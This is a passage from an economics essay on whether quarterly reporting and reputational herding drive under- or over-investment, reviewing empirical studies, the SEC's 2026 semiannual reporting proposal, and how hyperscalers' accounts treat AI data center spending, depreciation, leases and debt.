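Managers may also worry about their own reputations. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed that a manager may ignore good private information and copy another company's investment, because a mistake hurts the manager's reputation less when others make it too.

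Two managers decide, one after the other, whether to invest. Each is equally likely to be able or weak, and neither knows which they are. The investment is equally likely to succeed or fail. Able managers all receive the same forecast, which is right 80% of the time, while weak managers' forecasts are no better than a coin toss. Afterward, employers compare each manager's decision with the result and with the other manager's decision. If employers think the second manager follows his or her own forecast, they estimate the chance that this manager is able as follows.

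| Second manager's decision | Turns out right | Turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the first manager's | 65% | 46% |
| Different from the first manager's | 53% | 13% |

In this example, two able managers always agree, so disagreement suggests that at least one is weak. A mistake both make is easier to forgive, because able managers sometimes receive the same wrong forecast.

If the first manager invests and the second receives a bad forecast, the two forecasts cancel out, leaving an even chance of success. The second manager can expect an average rating of about 56% by copying the first, compared with 33% by staying out. The second manager therefore invests, even if shareholders would lose more from failure than they would gain from success.

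Ottaviani and Sørensen (2000), in a comment on the paper, showed that copying doesn't require able managers to make the same mistakes, except in special cases such as the even odds used here. If success already looks somewhat more likely than failure, a manager who cares about reputation may copy an earlier investor even when able managers' forecasts are independent. Ottaviani and Sørensen also pointed out that managers who care only about profit may copy one another, because an earlier decision reveals what someone else knew. Similar spending by several companies therefore doesn't show that their managers fear for their careers.

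The theory seems to plausibly explain some of the hyperscalers' behavior, since a chief executive who missed AI while every rival invested would struggle to justify the decision. But it doesn't explain Apple, which had the cash to join in and didn't. It also fits a hired manager better than a founder who can't be dismissed.

### Observations that would separate the models

A rise in the share price after a company announces more spending is weak evidence about whether it is investing too little or too much. In Stein's model, managers demand such high returns that any project they approve is good news, so the price rises even though the company invests too little. In Bebchuk and Stole's over-investment case, the price can also rise, because investors take heavy spending as a sign of strong opportunities.

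The returns that companies eventually earn would be more useful evidence. If Stein is right, investments that investors can't see should earn well above the required return, because managers would have rejected the less profitable ones. Overspending to impress investors would push the return on data centers below that level. A race or widespread copying could also do this, so low returns alone wouldn't identify the cause.

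The timing of managers' stock sales could help show whether concern about the share price drives investment. Managers have more reason to care about the price when they are about to sell. If that concern drives investment, a company should announce more data centers before a sale while cutting things investors can't see, such as maintenance or customer support. A company that was only trying to beat its rivals would have no particular reason to change its spending before a sale.

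Comparing listed and unlisted companies could also help. *Does the Stock Market Harm Investment Incentives?* derives predictions that distinguish short-termism from empire-building, managers' tendency to expand a company for their own benefit, and tests them on listed and unlisted American firms. In AI, xAI built its first Memphis data center quickly while it was private and published no quarterly results, so rapid building doesn't require quarterly reporting. But private companies still have to impress investors when they raise money, so concern about valuation may still have influenced xAI.

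If one large company cut its spending sharply, the response of the others would help show whether they are racing or copying one another. In the five-firm contest described earlier, each firm spends $160 billion. If one dropped out, the other four would each raise their spending to about $188 billion, because there would be more business left to win. Managers who were copying one another to protect their reputations would be more likely to cut back too, because doing so would be safer. This test requires the first company to cut back because of a problem specific to it, since bad news about AI demand would make everyone cut back under either theory.

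If the SEC adopts its proposal, researchers could test the model by Gigler and colleagues on companies that switch to half-yearly reports. Those with impatient shareholders should move toward projects that pay off more slowly, while a race between companies would continue much as before. But companies would choose whether to switch, and those already planning slower projects might be the most likely to do so.

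## Studies of reporting frequency, earnings targets and stock listing

Regulators have several times changed how often companies must report, so economists can check whether investment changed too. The main American changes came in 1955 and 1970. Britain began requiring a lighter kind of quarterly report in 2007 and stopped in 2014. Other studies compare companies that narrowly met analysts' forecasts with those that narrowly missed them, or listed companies with private ones. The results conflict, and few of the companies studied resemble Microsoft or Amazon.

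### The American changes of 1955 and 1970

American companies have filed annual reports with the SEC since 1935. In 1946 the SEC told some of them to publish sales figures every quarter. In 1952 it proposed quarterly profit statements as well but never adopted the proposal, and in 1953 it dropped the requirement for sales figures. In 1955 it introduced half-yearly reports, which contained a few lines of the income statement, with no detailed balance sheet and no discussion by management. In 1969 a review led by Francis Wheat, an SEC commissioner, recommended regular quarterly reports, and the SEC introduced Form 10-Q the following year.

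In 1929 the New York Stock Exchange asked all its listed companies to commit to quarterly reports, and about 90% of its active American companies were complying before the SEC's 1955 rule. The American Stock Exchange and the regional exchanges didn't press for quarterly reports until 1962. Some companies therefore had to start reporting more often in years when others kept the same reporting frequency.

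Kraft and colleagues used that difference to estimate how more frequent reporting affects investment. They measured the change in investment at companies that had to report more often, then subtracted the change over the same years at companies whose schedule stayed the same. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, removes the effect of a boom or recession that hit both groups alike. Suppose yearly investment fell from 10% of total assets to 9% in the first group and rose from 10% to 10.7% in the second. The estimated effect of more frequent reporting would be a fall of 1.7 percentage points.

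Estimates of the fall in annual spending on buildings and equipment range from 1.5% to 1.9% of total assets, or $1.5 million to $1.9 million for a company with $100 million of assets. The fall lasted at least five years. The two groups' investment had moved together before the change, which makes it more plausible that the reports caused the later gap.

Sales growth slowed as investment fell, and companies earned less revenue and profit on each dollar of assets. These results don't fit the explanation that quarterly reports reduced investment by exposing waste, because companies should then have produced as much as before with less equipment. Most of the fall in investment came from industries where capital investment takes longer to raise profit, as the theory of short-termism predicts. Kraft and colleagues found no similar fall in inventories, cash and other assets that pay off quickly.

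The study lacked usable data on research spending and managers' pay, so it couldn't test whether companies with more impatient managers cut more. It controlled for shocks to particular industries and states, but those controls wouldn't account for a setback that hit mainly companies on the smaller exchanges. The companies that switched were presumably smaller on average, since most companies on the New York Stock Exchange already reported quarterly.

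### Britain's lighter reports

In 2007, under a European Union directive, Britain began requiring companies to publish two interim management statements a year in addition to their half-yearly and annual accounts. Each statement had to explain important events and describe the company's financial position in general terms, but didn't have to include sales or profit figures. The regulator dropped the requirement in November 2014, partly because the 2012 Kay report had recommended doing so to relieve short-term pressure on executives.

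In *Consequences of More Frequent Reporting*, Nallareddy, Pozen and Rajgopal (2019) used data from 2005 to 2015 to compare British companies that a new rule forced to start publishing quarterly statements with those that already did so by choice. Investment changed by about the same amount in both groups, whether measured as capital spending, plant and equipment, research or intangible assets. Because the financial crisis began soon after the rule took effect, they repeated the comparison using 2011 to 2013 instead of 2008 to 2010 and found the same result.

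The end of the rule gave researchers less data. By October 2016 only 45 companies, 9% of the sample, had stopped reporting quarterly, so a study could easily miss a moderate effect. These companies had also chosen to stop, so they may have differed from those that continued.

The best explanation for the different American and British results is that few British companies published quarterly accounts, and a manager has little reason to cut investment to improve a quarterly profit figure that the company never publishes. Kraft and colleagues cite an earlier version of the British study, in which 94% of the companies forced to start quarterly reporting issued statements without quarterly sales and earnings. The rule even seems to have led some companies to publish fewer figures. Among those that had been reporting quarterly by choice, the share that published both sales and earnings fell from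 52% in 2005 to 19% in 2010, perhaps because the regulator had made it clear that a description was enough.

Some of the British evidence doesn't fit this explanation so well. Nallareddy and colleagues found no fall in investment even among companies that did publish figures, although only about 8% of companies did so in 2010. Voluntary reporters that stopped publishing quarterly figures also didn't start to invest more, and companies newly forced to report didn't fall behind, as they should have if quarterly figures hold investment back. The share of companies that gave yearly guidance on sales or earnings rose from 28% to 50% between 2005 and 2010, so investors had more targets to hold managers to, even with fewer quarterly figures.

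The difference in period is a weaker explanation. Nallareddy and colleagues list several ways pressure on managers has grown since 1970, including shorter chief executive tenures, activist hedge funds and shareholders who hold a stock for less than a year on average. These changes should have made the British effect larger than the American one.

Quarterly reports could also change how managers run a business without changing total investment. *The Real Effects of Mandatory Quarterly Reporting* (2017), by Jürgen Ernstberger and co-authors, found that the EU requirement led companies to manipulate their operations to reach earnings targets. One common method is to make more than the company can sell. Suppose a factory has fixed costs of $100 a quarter and sells 100 units. If it makes 100 units, all $100 counts against profit. If it makes 125, accountants assign a fifth of the fixed costs to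 the 25 unsold units, so reported profit rises by $20 without extra sales.

Nallareddy and colleagues doubt this result. In one comparison, the estimated manipulation is about 1.6 times as large as the companies' earnings, which is hard to believe. The original study also relied on a database that fills gaps by splitting half-yearly profit into two equal quarters, so it included some quarterly figures that companies never reported. Even if the result is right, hyperscalers can't use this method with data centers, because they can't store unused computing time and sell it the next quarter.

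### Companies that just meet analysts' forecasts

*The Economic Implications of Corporate Financial Reporting* (2005), by John Graham, Campbell Harvey and Shivaram Rajgopal, reports a survey in which 78% of executives would give up value for smoother earnings. Kraft and colleagues describe the 78% as willing to sacrifice value to meet a quarterly earnings target, which isn't quite what the survey asked. Of all respondents, 52% would accept a small loss of value, 24% a moderate one and 2% a large one.

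*The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (Terry, 2022) reports that around 90% of the executives surveyed felt pressure to meet earnings targets, and almost half said they would reject a worthwhile project rather than miss analysts' forecasts. The survey is good evidence that executives feel pressure, but much weaker evidence of how much investment they cut, because people may not do what they say they would.

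Terry looked for the cuts in the accounts of about 1,500 listed American companies between 1990 and 2018. The companies were mostly large, and in 2018 they did about half of the country's research and development. Many more of them met or narrowly beat analysts' profit forecasts than narrowly missed them, which suggests that some managers adjust profit to meet the forecast. The table compares companies that just met the forecast with those that just missed it. The ranges are calculated from Terry's standard errors.

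| Yearly growth in | Just met minus just missed, percentage points | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development | −4.4 | −7.5 to −1.4 |
| Selling, general and administrative costs | −3.5 | −5.5 to −1.5 |
| Capital spending | −2.0 | −5.0 to 1.0 |

Terry attributes the difference to depreciation, which reduces the effect of equipment purchases on the current year's profit. But the ranges overlap a lot, and the one for capital spending includes a fall of 5 percentage points. The data therefore show that companies near a forecast cut research, but not that they keep capital spending unchanged.

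Growth in new patents was also 23 percentage points lower over the following four years at companies that had narrowly met the forecast, so creative accounting probably doesn't fully explain the research figures. Managers also had reason to avoid a miss. Chief executives and finance chiefs earned about 3.6% more when their companies narrowly met the forecast, and they were 3.6 percentage points less likely to leave within a year, against an average departure rate of 12.3%.

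A company may land just above a forecast because it cut research, and Terry treats the gap in research growth as a sign that such cuts happen. Terry doesn't claim that meeting a forecast causes lower research growth.

Terry estimated the total cost of earnings targets with a model in which managers like to spend more on research than is good for shareholders, perhaps because it makes their company bigger and more prestigious. Boards respond by penalizing managers who miss profit forecasts. The penalties raise the value of the average firm by about 1%, but they also cut research that would have helped other companies, which lowers the economy's annual growth by about 0.05 percentage points. After five years, output is about 0.25% lower, or $75 billion a year in an economy of $30 trillion.

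In the model, shareholders gain from short-term pressure and everyone else loses, which supports both sides of the argument about short-termism. The shareholders' gain depends on the assumption that managers would otherwise overspend on research. If the pressure comes mainly from traders who misread one quarter's results, as in Stein's model, shareholders may lose as well. Terry accepts that some of the pressure probably comes from the market.

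### Listed and private companies

Private companies don't have to please stock market investors every quarter, so several researchers have compared them with listed ones. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (2015, previously titled *Does the Stock Market Harm Investment Incentives?*), by John Asker, Joan Farre-Mensa and Alexander Ljungqvist, compared listed American companies with private ones of similar size in the same industries. According to Kraft and colleagues' summary, the private companies invested more, by 3.7% to 6.8% of assets. Listed companies also responded less to new opportunities, especially in industries where share prices react strongly to earnings news.

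That gap is about two to four and a half times the fall that Kraft and colleagues found after companies began to report more often. If both estimates are right and also hold in other periods, reporting frequency explains less than half of the difference between listed and private companies. The rest would come from other features of the stock market, or from differences between the companies that the matching missed.

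Later studies found the opposite. *Do Private Firms Invest Differently than Public Firms?* (2016), by Erik Gilje and Jérôme Taillard, examined more than 74,000 projects in the American natural gas industry and found that private companies responded less than listed ones to new opportunities. When an opportunity needed a lot of capital, private companies tended to sell it to a listed company that could raise the money.

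In *Investment Differences between Public and Private Firms* (2021), Naomi Feldman and co-authors used American tax returns, which cover private companies far more completely than commercial databases do. After adjusting for differences between listed and private companies, they found that listed companies invested more, particularly in research. Companies also shifted their investment toward research after they went public, and away from it after they went private.

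Listing may change the kind of research a company does as well as the amount. Shai Bernstein, in *Does Going Public Affect Innovation?* (2015), compared companies that completed a planned stock listing with companies that withdrew theirs after share prices fell. The companies that listed lost some of their best inventors and their own inventions became less influential, but they bought more technology from outside.

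These studies don't show that listing generally reduces investment. The natural gas study is the closest to AI infrastructure, because drilling also requires large sums before it earns any revenue. It suggests that for such projects, access to capital may matter more than not having to report results every quarter.

### The skeptics' case

Steven Kaplan, an economist at the University of Chicago, questioned in *Are U.S. Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018) whether short-termism had done the damage critics expected. They had been accusing American companies of it since about 1980. If companies had given up good projects for that long, their profits should have suffered by 2018, but profits were close to record levels as a share of the economy. Venture capital and private equity funds, which can wait years for a return, should also have made large profits easily from the projects that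 listed companies rejected, but Kaplan saw little sign that they had.

Mark Roe, a law professor at Harvard, made a similar argument in *Missing the Target* (2022). He pointed out that American research spending had grown, and that capital spending had weakened in other rich countries too, including some where the stock market has less influence over companies. Investors also placed very high values on companies such as Amazon and Google, which had spent heavily for years to earn profits far in the future.

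These arguments work well against the claim that short-termism has greatly damaged the American economy, but they don't rule out a smaller effect. A loss of 0.05 percentage points of growth a year would be almost impossible to see in national statistics, and high profits are consistent with Terry's model, in which short-term pressure makes companies more valuable.

### The SEC's 2026 proposal

Under the SEC's proposal of May 5, 2026, a company could choose half-yearly reporting for the year ahead by ticking a box on its annual report. Otherwise, it would keep filing quarterly. The new half-yearly report, Form 10-S, would contain the same kinds of information as a 10-Q and need the same review by an accountant, according to Cohen, Downes and Schollmeyer (2026), in *SEC Proposes to Implement Optional Semiannual Reporting*.

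In *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*, SEC chair Atkins (2026) presents semiannual reporting mainly as a way to persuade more companies to go public and stay public. McGee and Gillison report that stock exchanges and some large companies, such as JPMorgan Chase, support it because they think quarterly reports are expensive and encourage short-term thinking.

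The cost argument applies mostly to small companies. In a 2019 Nasdaq survey that the SEC cites, the typical company spent $75,000 a quarter on compliance, or about $96,000 in 2025 prices. The highest answer was equivalent to about $8.9 million. Half-yearly reporting would replace three 10-Qs with one 10-S, so even the company with the highest costs would save about $18 million a year, less than a ten-thousandth of Alphabet's planned capex for 2026.

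Most public comments opposed the change. Axios' *Almost nobody wants this SEC change* (2026) counted about 169,000 individual comments by late July, plus close to 52,000 sent through petitions and form letters. Tzachi Zach, an accounting professor at Ohio State University, used AI to sort them. His *SEC Semi-Annual Reporting Proposal Tracker (S7-2026-15)* (2026) ran each letter through the AI model Claude three times with different instructions and used the majority result. A second model, ChatGPT, gave the same result for 132 of 137 letters in an early check. By August 8, 99.5% of the original letters opposed the change, according to Roland's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests* (2026).

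The letters aren't a representative sample, because people who object to a rule are more likely to write and campaigns encouraged them to. Surveys find more division. The CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, asked more than 2,500 members, and about 70% opposed letting companies choose how often to report. In Nasdaq's survey of 183 listed companies, 75% thought that they or their investors would benefit from half-yearly reports.

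Several organizations questioned whether the change would achieve its purpose. NASAA (2026), the association of state securities regulators, argued that the SEC had never properly diagnosed why American stock markets were attracting fewer companies. CCMR argued that short-termism, if it exists, probably has many causes that less frequent reporting would not remove. The Investment Company Institute (2026), which represents the fund industry, wanted to keep quarterly filings but was open to shortening them, which would reduce costs without making investors wait six months for accounts.

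Some accounting researchers support letting companies choose how often to report. According to Rice Business' *10-Q rarely breaks earnings news, so why keep it*, K. Ramesh of Rice University co-wrote a letter arguing that companies differ too much in size, age and complexity for one schedule to suit them all. Ramesh and Edward Li had earlier found that share prices don't react significantly to a 10-Q when the company has already published an earnings release.

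In Britain, investment didn't rise when companies could report less often, and companies that stopped reporting quarterly were more likely to lose analyst coverage. This evidence supports the Wharton professors' criticism, in Knowledge at Wharton in November 2026, that the SEC overstated the benefits of less frequent reporting and understated the harms.

An American study of the mid-century rule changes also suggests that reporting less often could raise companies' cost of capital, the return that investors require. According to Nallareddy and colleagues, the study found that more frequent reports lowered this cost by more than 0.6 percentage points. A typical company in Nasdaq's survey would save about $190,000 a year by filing two fewer reports. With $32 million of capital, a rise of 0.6 percentage points would cancel that saving. The modern effect may be far smaller, since investors now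 have many other sources of information, but even a small increase could outweigh the savings.

The study by Kraft and colleagues remains the best evidence for the SEC's position because it covers US companies and measures investment directly. It is an imperfect comparison, though, because it examines companies that had to start reporting more often in the 1950s and 1960s, whereas the SEC would let companies choose to report less often. The companies with the most to gain from hiding bad results might be among the first to switch.

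Keep It Quarterly, a campaign against the change, claims in *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) that the SEC intends to go ahead anyway. The SEC had not adopted the rule as of early December 2026. If it does, companies could start reporting half-yearly as soon as 2027, according to the CFA Institute.

### Applying the evidence to hyperscalers

The proposal would probably do little to change the pressure on a company like Alphabet, because it wouldn't affect voluntary earnings releases and calls. The SEC calculates that larger companies publish an earnings release with about 92% of their quarterly and annual reports, compared with 56% for smaller companies. Cohen and colleagues expect many companies that switch to keep releasing quarterly results, and think small companies are more likely than large ones to stop. In Britain and the EU, some large multinationals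 kept a form of quarterly reporting after the rules changed because investors asked for it, according to AB magazine's *US mulls end to quarterly reporting*.

If a hyperscaler stopped filing 10-Qs, investors would lose details more than headline figures. Capex and profit appear in the earnings release, but long-term lease commitments often appear only in the notes to the accounts.

If the American estimates of a fall in investment of 1.5% to 1.9% of assets applied to today's hyperscalers, quarterly reporting would reduce investment by roughly $9 billion to $11 billion a year at a company with $600 billion of assets. That is about 5% of what Alphabet plans to spend in 2026. The true figure could be higher, because hyperscalers invest an unusually large share of their assets each year. It could also be close to zero, because they have far more cash and analyst coverage than the companies that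 switched to more frequent reporting in the 1950s and 1960s.

Kraft and colleagues found the largest cuts in investments that were slow to raise profit. A data center under construction fits that description, but one with power and chips can earn rent immediately if customers are waiting. Quarterly pressure should therefore reduce spending on sites that won't open for years more than spending on servers for a finished building.

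Terry's results suggest that research is at greater risk of cuts than data centers, but they apply mainly to companies close to their earnings forecast, since a company comfortably ahead doesn't need to cut anything to meet it. A hyperscaler whose profits fell short might first cut projects that investors can't see and keep building data centers.

Nearly all of this research examines whether companies invest too little. Kraft and colleagues also considered whether companies invested too much, but only in the period before they began to report more often. The studies leave open whether quarterly reporting could encourage a company to build too many data centers to impress investors.

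Even the direction of the American result may not apply to hyperscalers. The half-yearly reports of 1955 had no statement of cash flows, so investors could see that profit had fallen but not how much the company was investing. Investors today can see how much hyperscalers invest, and in the model by Bebchuk and Stole, making investment visible can turn under-investment into over-investment.

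## What quarterly accounts show about a data center

A hyperscaler's quarterly accounts show how much it spends on data centers and how much profit it makes, but the two figures are only loosely connected. The company pays for a server within months, deducts its cost from profit over about six years, and may deduct the cost of the building over forty.

### Alphabet's third quarter of 2026

Alphabet spent $51.4 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, most of it on technical infrastructure. The company said on its earnings call, which Fitzgerald quotes, about 65% of the infrastructure spending went on servers and networking equipment with useful lives of six years. The other 35% went on data centers with lives of seven to 40 years. The table counts the whole $51.4 billion as technical infrastructure and uses a 20-year life for the data centers.

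| | Spending, $ billion | Assumed life, quarters | Charge per quarter, $ billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servers and networks | 33.4 | 24 | 1.39 |
| Data centers | 18.0 | 80 | 0.22 |
| **Total** | **51.4** | | **1.62** |

In its first full quarter of use, $51.4 billion of equipment lowers profit by about $1.6 billion, or three cents for each dollar spent. Alphabet's operating profit that quarter was $40.6 billion. The guess about how long buildings last has little effect on the result, because the quarterly charge would be $2.0 billion if they all lasted seven years and $1.5 billion if they all lasted 40.

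Alphabet's *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the previous quarter allows a rough check of the assumed lives. At the end of June, the company had $247.2 billion of technical infrastructure in service, about 60% of it servers and network equipment. Those lives imply depreciation of $7.4 billion a quarter. Rijo reports that Alphabet charged $8.4 billion in the third quarter, but that figure also covers offices and equipment added since June, so the assumptions look about right.

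Depreciation starts only when an asset goes into service. At the end of June, Alphabet had another $122.8 billion of assets that weren't yet in service, up from $78.6 billion six months earlier. Once in service, they would add about $3.9 billion a quarter to depreciation on the same assumptions, or less if they were mostly buildings. In the second quarter, Alphabet also added $363 million of interest to the cost of assets under construction, so it will charge that interest to profit over the assets' lives instead of immediately.

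### Repeating the purchase

One quarter's spending barely affects profit, but Alphabet buys more equipment every quarter. The next table shows the charge for new equipment, assuming that Alphabet spends $51.4 billion each quarter and starts using the equipment immediately. It excludes charges for older equipment, which end as that equipment reaches the end of its assumed life.

| Quarters of spending | Charge per quarter if servers last six years, $ billion | Charge per quarter if servers last three years, $ billion |
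|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 12.0 |
| 8 | 12.9 | 24.1 |
| 12 | 19.4 | 36.1 |
| 24 | 38.8 | 38.8 |

After three years, the quarterly depreciation charge would equal almost half of Alphabet's present operating profit if servers were depreciated over six years, and nearly 90% if they were depreciated over three. The two columns show the same charge after six years because by then the charge equals quarterly spending on servers under either assumption. But if servers lasted only three years, the same spending would keep half as many running as if they lasted six.

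So far, Alphabet's operating profit has risen by more than its depreciation charge. Quarterly capex more than doubled in the year to September 2026, while quarterly depreciation rose by $2.8 billion and operating profit by more than $9 billion. Most of the profit increase came from Google Cloud, where quarterly operating profit grew from $3.6 billion to $11.1 billion, according to Xinhua.

Research spending reduces profit much sooner than data center spending does. Alphabet spent $18.2 billion on research and development in the second quarter and charged all of it against that quarter's profit. To raise the quarter's profit by $1 billion, a manager could cut research by $1 billion or forgo about $32 billion of servers and buildings. This is why models of short-term pressure predict that companies will cut research before data centers. The two categories overlap, because companies also depreciate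 the chips their researchers use, though not the researchers' salaries.

### The dispute over useful lives

Managers choose the useful life of servers, and the hyperscalers have mostly lengthened it since 2020. Alphabet raised it from three years to four in 2021 and to six in 2023. Microsoft made the same two changes in its 2021 and 2023 financial years, and Amazon reached six years in 2024. The essay *AI Capex Arms Race* estimates that these changes reduce depreciation by billions of dollars a year.

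Amazon then partly reversed course. At the end of 2024, it took a $920 million charge for retiring some servers and network equipment early. From January 2025, it cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the faster pace of technology, particularly AI. It expected this change to lower that year's operating profit by $700 million. The same month, Meta lengthened its assumed server life to five and a half years.

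Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the American mortgage crash, thinks all these useful lives are too long. Nvidia releases a new generation of chips every 12 to 18 months, and Burry argues that each one shortens the economic life of the last. *Michael Burry Warned AI Chips Would Lose Value Fast* (Duprey, 2026) reports that Burry estimates the industry could understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028, and that he calls the practice "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". Fraud is a strong word here because companies publish the lives they assume, whereas WorldCom secretly recorded ordinary running costs as assets.

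The $176 billion figure dates from November 2025, before the companies announced their 2026 budgets, and the amount in dispute has grown since. If servers and networks take 65% of the roughly $800 billion that the five hyperscalers are spending this year, a three-year life would add about $200 billion to depreciation by the end of 2028 from the 2026 purchases alone.

Chips physically last longer than three years. *How Long Does a GPU Last?* (Zeoli, 2026) reports that Google Cloud kept Nvidia's P100 for about nine years and Microsoft's cloud kept the V100 for eight. At one American research center, operators replaced six cards in total while running 448 A100s for 895 days and 608 H100s for 146 days, a replacement rate of less than 1% a year for either chip.

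Chip rental prices are less stable. An H100 rented for more than $8 an hour in the summer of 2023. One-year H100 contracts fell to $1.70 an hour in October 2025, then recovered to $2.35 by March 2026. Amazon first offered the older A100 at $4.10 an hour in 2020. In September 2026 it rented for between $1.02 and $1.58 an hour and cost about $0.40 an hour to run. In August CoreWeave signed an A100 contract that lasts until 2029.

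These prices are some evidence against Burry's argument, and against the prediction by Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, that once the next generation shipped, "You couldn't give Hoppers away." The H100 belongs to the Hopper generation. In November 2026 Carmen Li, who runs the price-tracking firm Silicon Data, said rents for some older chips were rising. But Nvidia expects supply to stay short until at least early 2028, and owners can rent out almost any working chip during a shortage. Duprey warns that Nvidia's Rubin chips could ease the shortage and weaken demand for older ones.

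Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, argues that better software keeps old hardware productive. Research at Microsoft offers some support. In *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure*, St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues (2026) grouped requests to AI models by length so that long requests no longer held up short ones, which roughly halved the number of GPUs needed in one peak hour of real traffic. The method should help new chips too, though, and the researchers expect the price of a given quality of AI output to keep falling. An old chip would then have to produce more each year to earn the same money.

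Accounting rules also let a chip lose a lot of value before its owner has to record the loss. American companies must write equipment down when the cash they expect from it, without discounting for time, falls below its value in the accounts. In Zeoli's example, an H100 costs $40,000, including its share of the server and network, and customers rent it 70% of the time. Spread over six years, the cost is $6,667 a year. The chip covers that at any rent above about $1.49 an hour, so even the October 2025 low in rents would not have forced a write-down. If rents fell below $1.49 and seemed likely to stay there, the owner would have to take a large loss in a single quarter. The test usually covers groups of assets, so profitable equipment in the same group can delay a write-down further.

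Zeoli thinks the argument about six-year depreciation misses a bigger problem. Companies charge equal amounts each year, but chips earn most when they are new. An H100 bought in late 2023 netted $32,500 in its first year and should net about $12,000 in its sixth. Depreciation equals 21% of that net cash in the first year and 56% in the last, so a young chip looks far more profitable than an old one. Because a growing company owns mostly young chips, Zeoli calculates that depreciation equals 31% of the fleet's net cash when the fleet grows by 50% a year, and 40% when it stops growing. Building more slowly would therefore lower reported margins even if every chip kept working, which gives managers who watch margins a reason to keep building.

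Equal yearly depreciation charges make early profits look better only if rents generally fall as chips age. A100 rents did fall over six years, but with long interruptions. The size of the effect depends on the 2023 shortage, when a new H100 rented for more than it ever has since. A chip bought at the bottom of the market in October 2025 would have earned more later than at first.

On present evidence, spreading the cost of the chips over six years is defensible, and three years looks too short. *How Old Are Meta's AI Chips?* (Rajgopal, 2026) separates whether a company spreads the cost too slowly from whether the investment earns more than it costs to fund. Old chips that still run are evidence only on the first question, so they don't show that the chips were worth buying.

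### What free cash flow adds

Alphabet had an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the third quarter. If it had deducted all of that quarter's capital spending instead of depreciation, it would have had an operating loss of $2.4 billion. Free cash flow, which also deducts capital spending in full, was minus $9.1 billion. It was minus $5.9 billion in the previous quarter, according to Gerut (2026) in *Alphabet’s Google Cloud revenue doubles to $31 billion*.

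Like profit, free cash flow can be misleading over a single quarter. Alphabet's figure included a $5.2 billion payment of a European antitrust fine and a $3.2 billion increase in inventory, which the company linked to selling its TPUs. Without those two items, free cash flow would have been slightly below zero. The fourth quarter looks worse, because Alphabet has to spend between $63 billion and $73 billion on capex to meet its guidance for the year, and its operations brought in $42.3 billion in the third quarter.

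Free cash flow is also a harsh measure of a growing company, because it subtracts the cost of a data center for new customers as well as the cost of replacing worn-out machines. The investor Warren Buffett suggested subtracting only what a business must spend to keep its competitive position. This amount can exceed depreciation and, as Rajgopal notes, Buffett admitted that it can only be estimated.

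Net profit is the least useful of these figures at the moment. Alphabet's net profit fell from $112.2 billion in the second quarter to $26.5 billion in the third, although operating profit hardly changed. Alphabet owns large stakes in other companies, including SpaceX. It recorded a gain of $99.0 billion on its shareholdings in the second quarter and a loss of $8.7 billion in the third.

### Orders and leases that haven't started

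Neither profit nor free cash flow includes equipment that a company has promised to buy but hasn't yet received. Alphabet's purchase commitments grew by $217 billion in the third quarter, more than four times the quarter's capex, to $924 billion. Alphabet said in its June filing that most of the total was for long-term supply agreements, which it expected to fulfill by about 2030. Its energy contracts last up to 26 years and generally require it to pay for a minimum amount of electricity, even if it uses less.

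When a company signs a lease on an unfinished data center, it likewise discloses the future rent in the notes to its accounts but adds no liability to its balance sheet until the landlord hands over the building. At the end of June, Alphabet had $20.6 billion of lease liabilities on its balance sheet and $85.2 billion of leases still to begin. By the end of September, the leases still to begin had grown to $130.5 billion, according to Rijo.

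The later accounting depends on the type of lease. Rent on an operating lease is a running cost that lowers both profit and free cash flow. A finance lease works more like a purchase on credit. The company depreciates the building, pays interest and gradually repays the debt. Those repayments count as financing, so Alphabet's measure of free cash flow excludes them. Alphabet's repayments came to only $840 million in the first half of 2026, but a company that relied heavily on finance leases could report much higher free cash flow than one that paid cash for the same buildings.

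A building's assumed life can determine whether its lease is a finance lease or an operating lease. Companies commonly treat a lease as a finance lease if it covers at least 75% of the building's remaining life. A 15-year lease meets that test if the building is expected to last 20 more years, but not if it is expected to last 30. This probably explains how Microsoft's new assumption about its buildings lowered its capex guidance in July 2026, since its capex includes finance leases but not operating leases.

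By the end of September, Alphabet had also given $98.5 billion of backstops and guarantees for other companies' data centers and for power equipment. If a tenant fails to pay for one of those data centers, Alphabet may have to pay instead. The guarantee helps the data center's owner borrow, and Alphabet spends little cash unless it has to cover a missed payment, which would most likely happen during a slump in demand for AI.

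### Jointly owned project companies

Meta's part-owned sites in Louisiana and Texas combine several of these methods. Other investors provide about $33 billion of the cost, nearly as much as Meta's third-quarter capex. If Meta had built the sites alone, its accounts would include the full $41 billion of construction and any borrowing to pay for it.

Whether a company must add a project company's assets and debts to its own depends largely on whether it directs the activities that most affect the project's results. Using the building isn't enough. Alphabet has decided that it doesn't direct those activities at several data center companies that it leases from or supports, so it keeps them out of its accounts. A 20% owner such as Meta can plausibly reach the same conclusion.

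Until the leases begin, Meta spends cash on its share of construction, but the sites add no rent and hardly any depreciation to its expenses. Fitzgerald, who has followed these companies' capex for years, could not tell whether Meta's 20% share would appear in its capex at all. Meta will have to record the leases in 2028 and 2029, and investors will then see a large new liability from a decision managers made years earlier.

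### Borrowing

Alphabet's long-term debt more than doubled in the first half of 2026, from $46.5 billion to $98.2 billion, not counting the notes it sold in the third quarter. Its second-quarter interest costs, including the part it added to construction costs, were $1.6 billion, up from about $350 million a year earlier. Meta's long-term debt had also more than doubled, to $58.7 billion, by early 2026, according to *AI Capex Arms Race*.

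Alphabet is in no danger from debt on this scale. In June it held $242.5 billion of cash and securities, more than twice its long-term debt. The dollar notes it sold early in the year had an average maturity of 15 years, and one sterling issue falls due in 2126, so these lenders can't demand their money back after a bad quarter. Alphabet also raised $49.6 billion by the end of June by selling shares, part of an $84.8 billion program, and stopped buying back its own stock.

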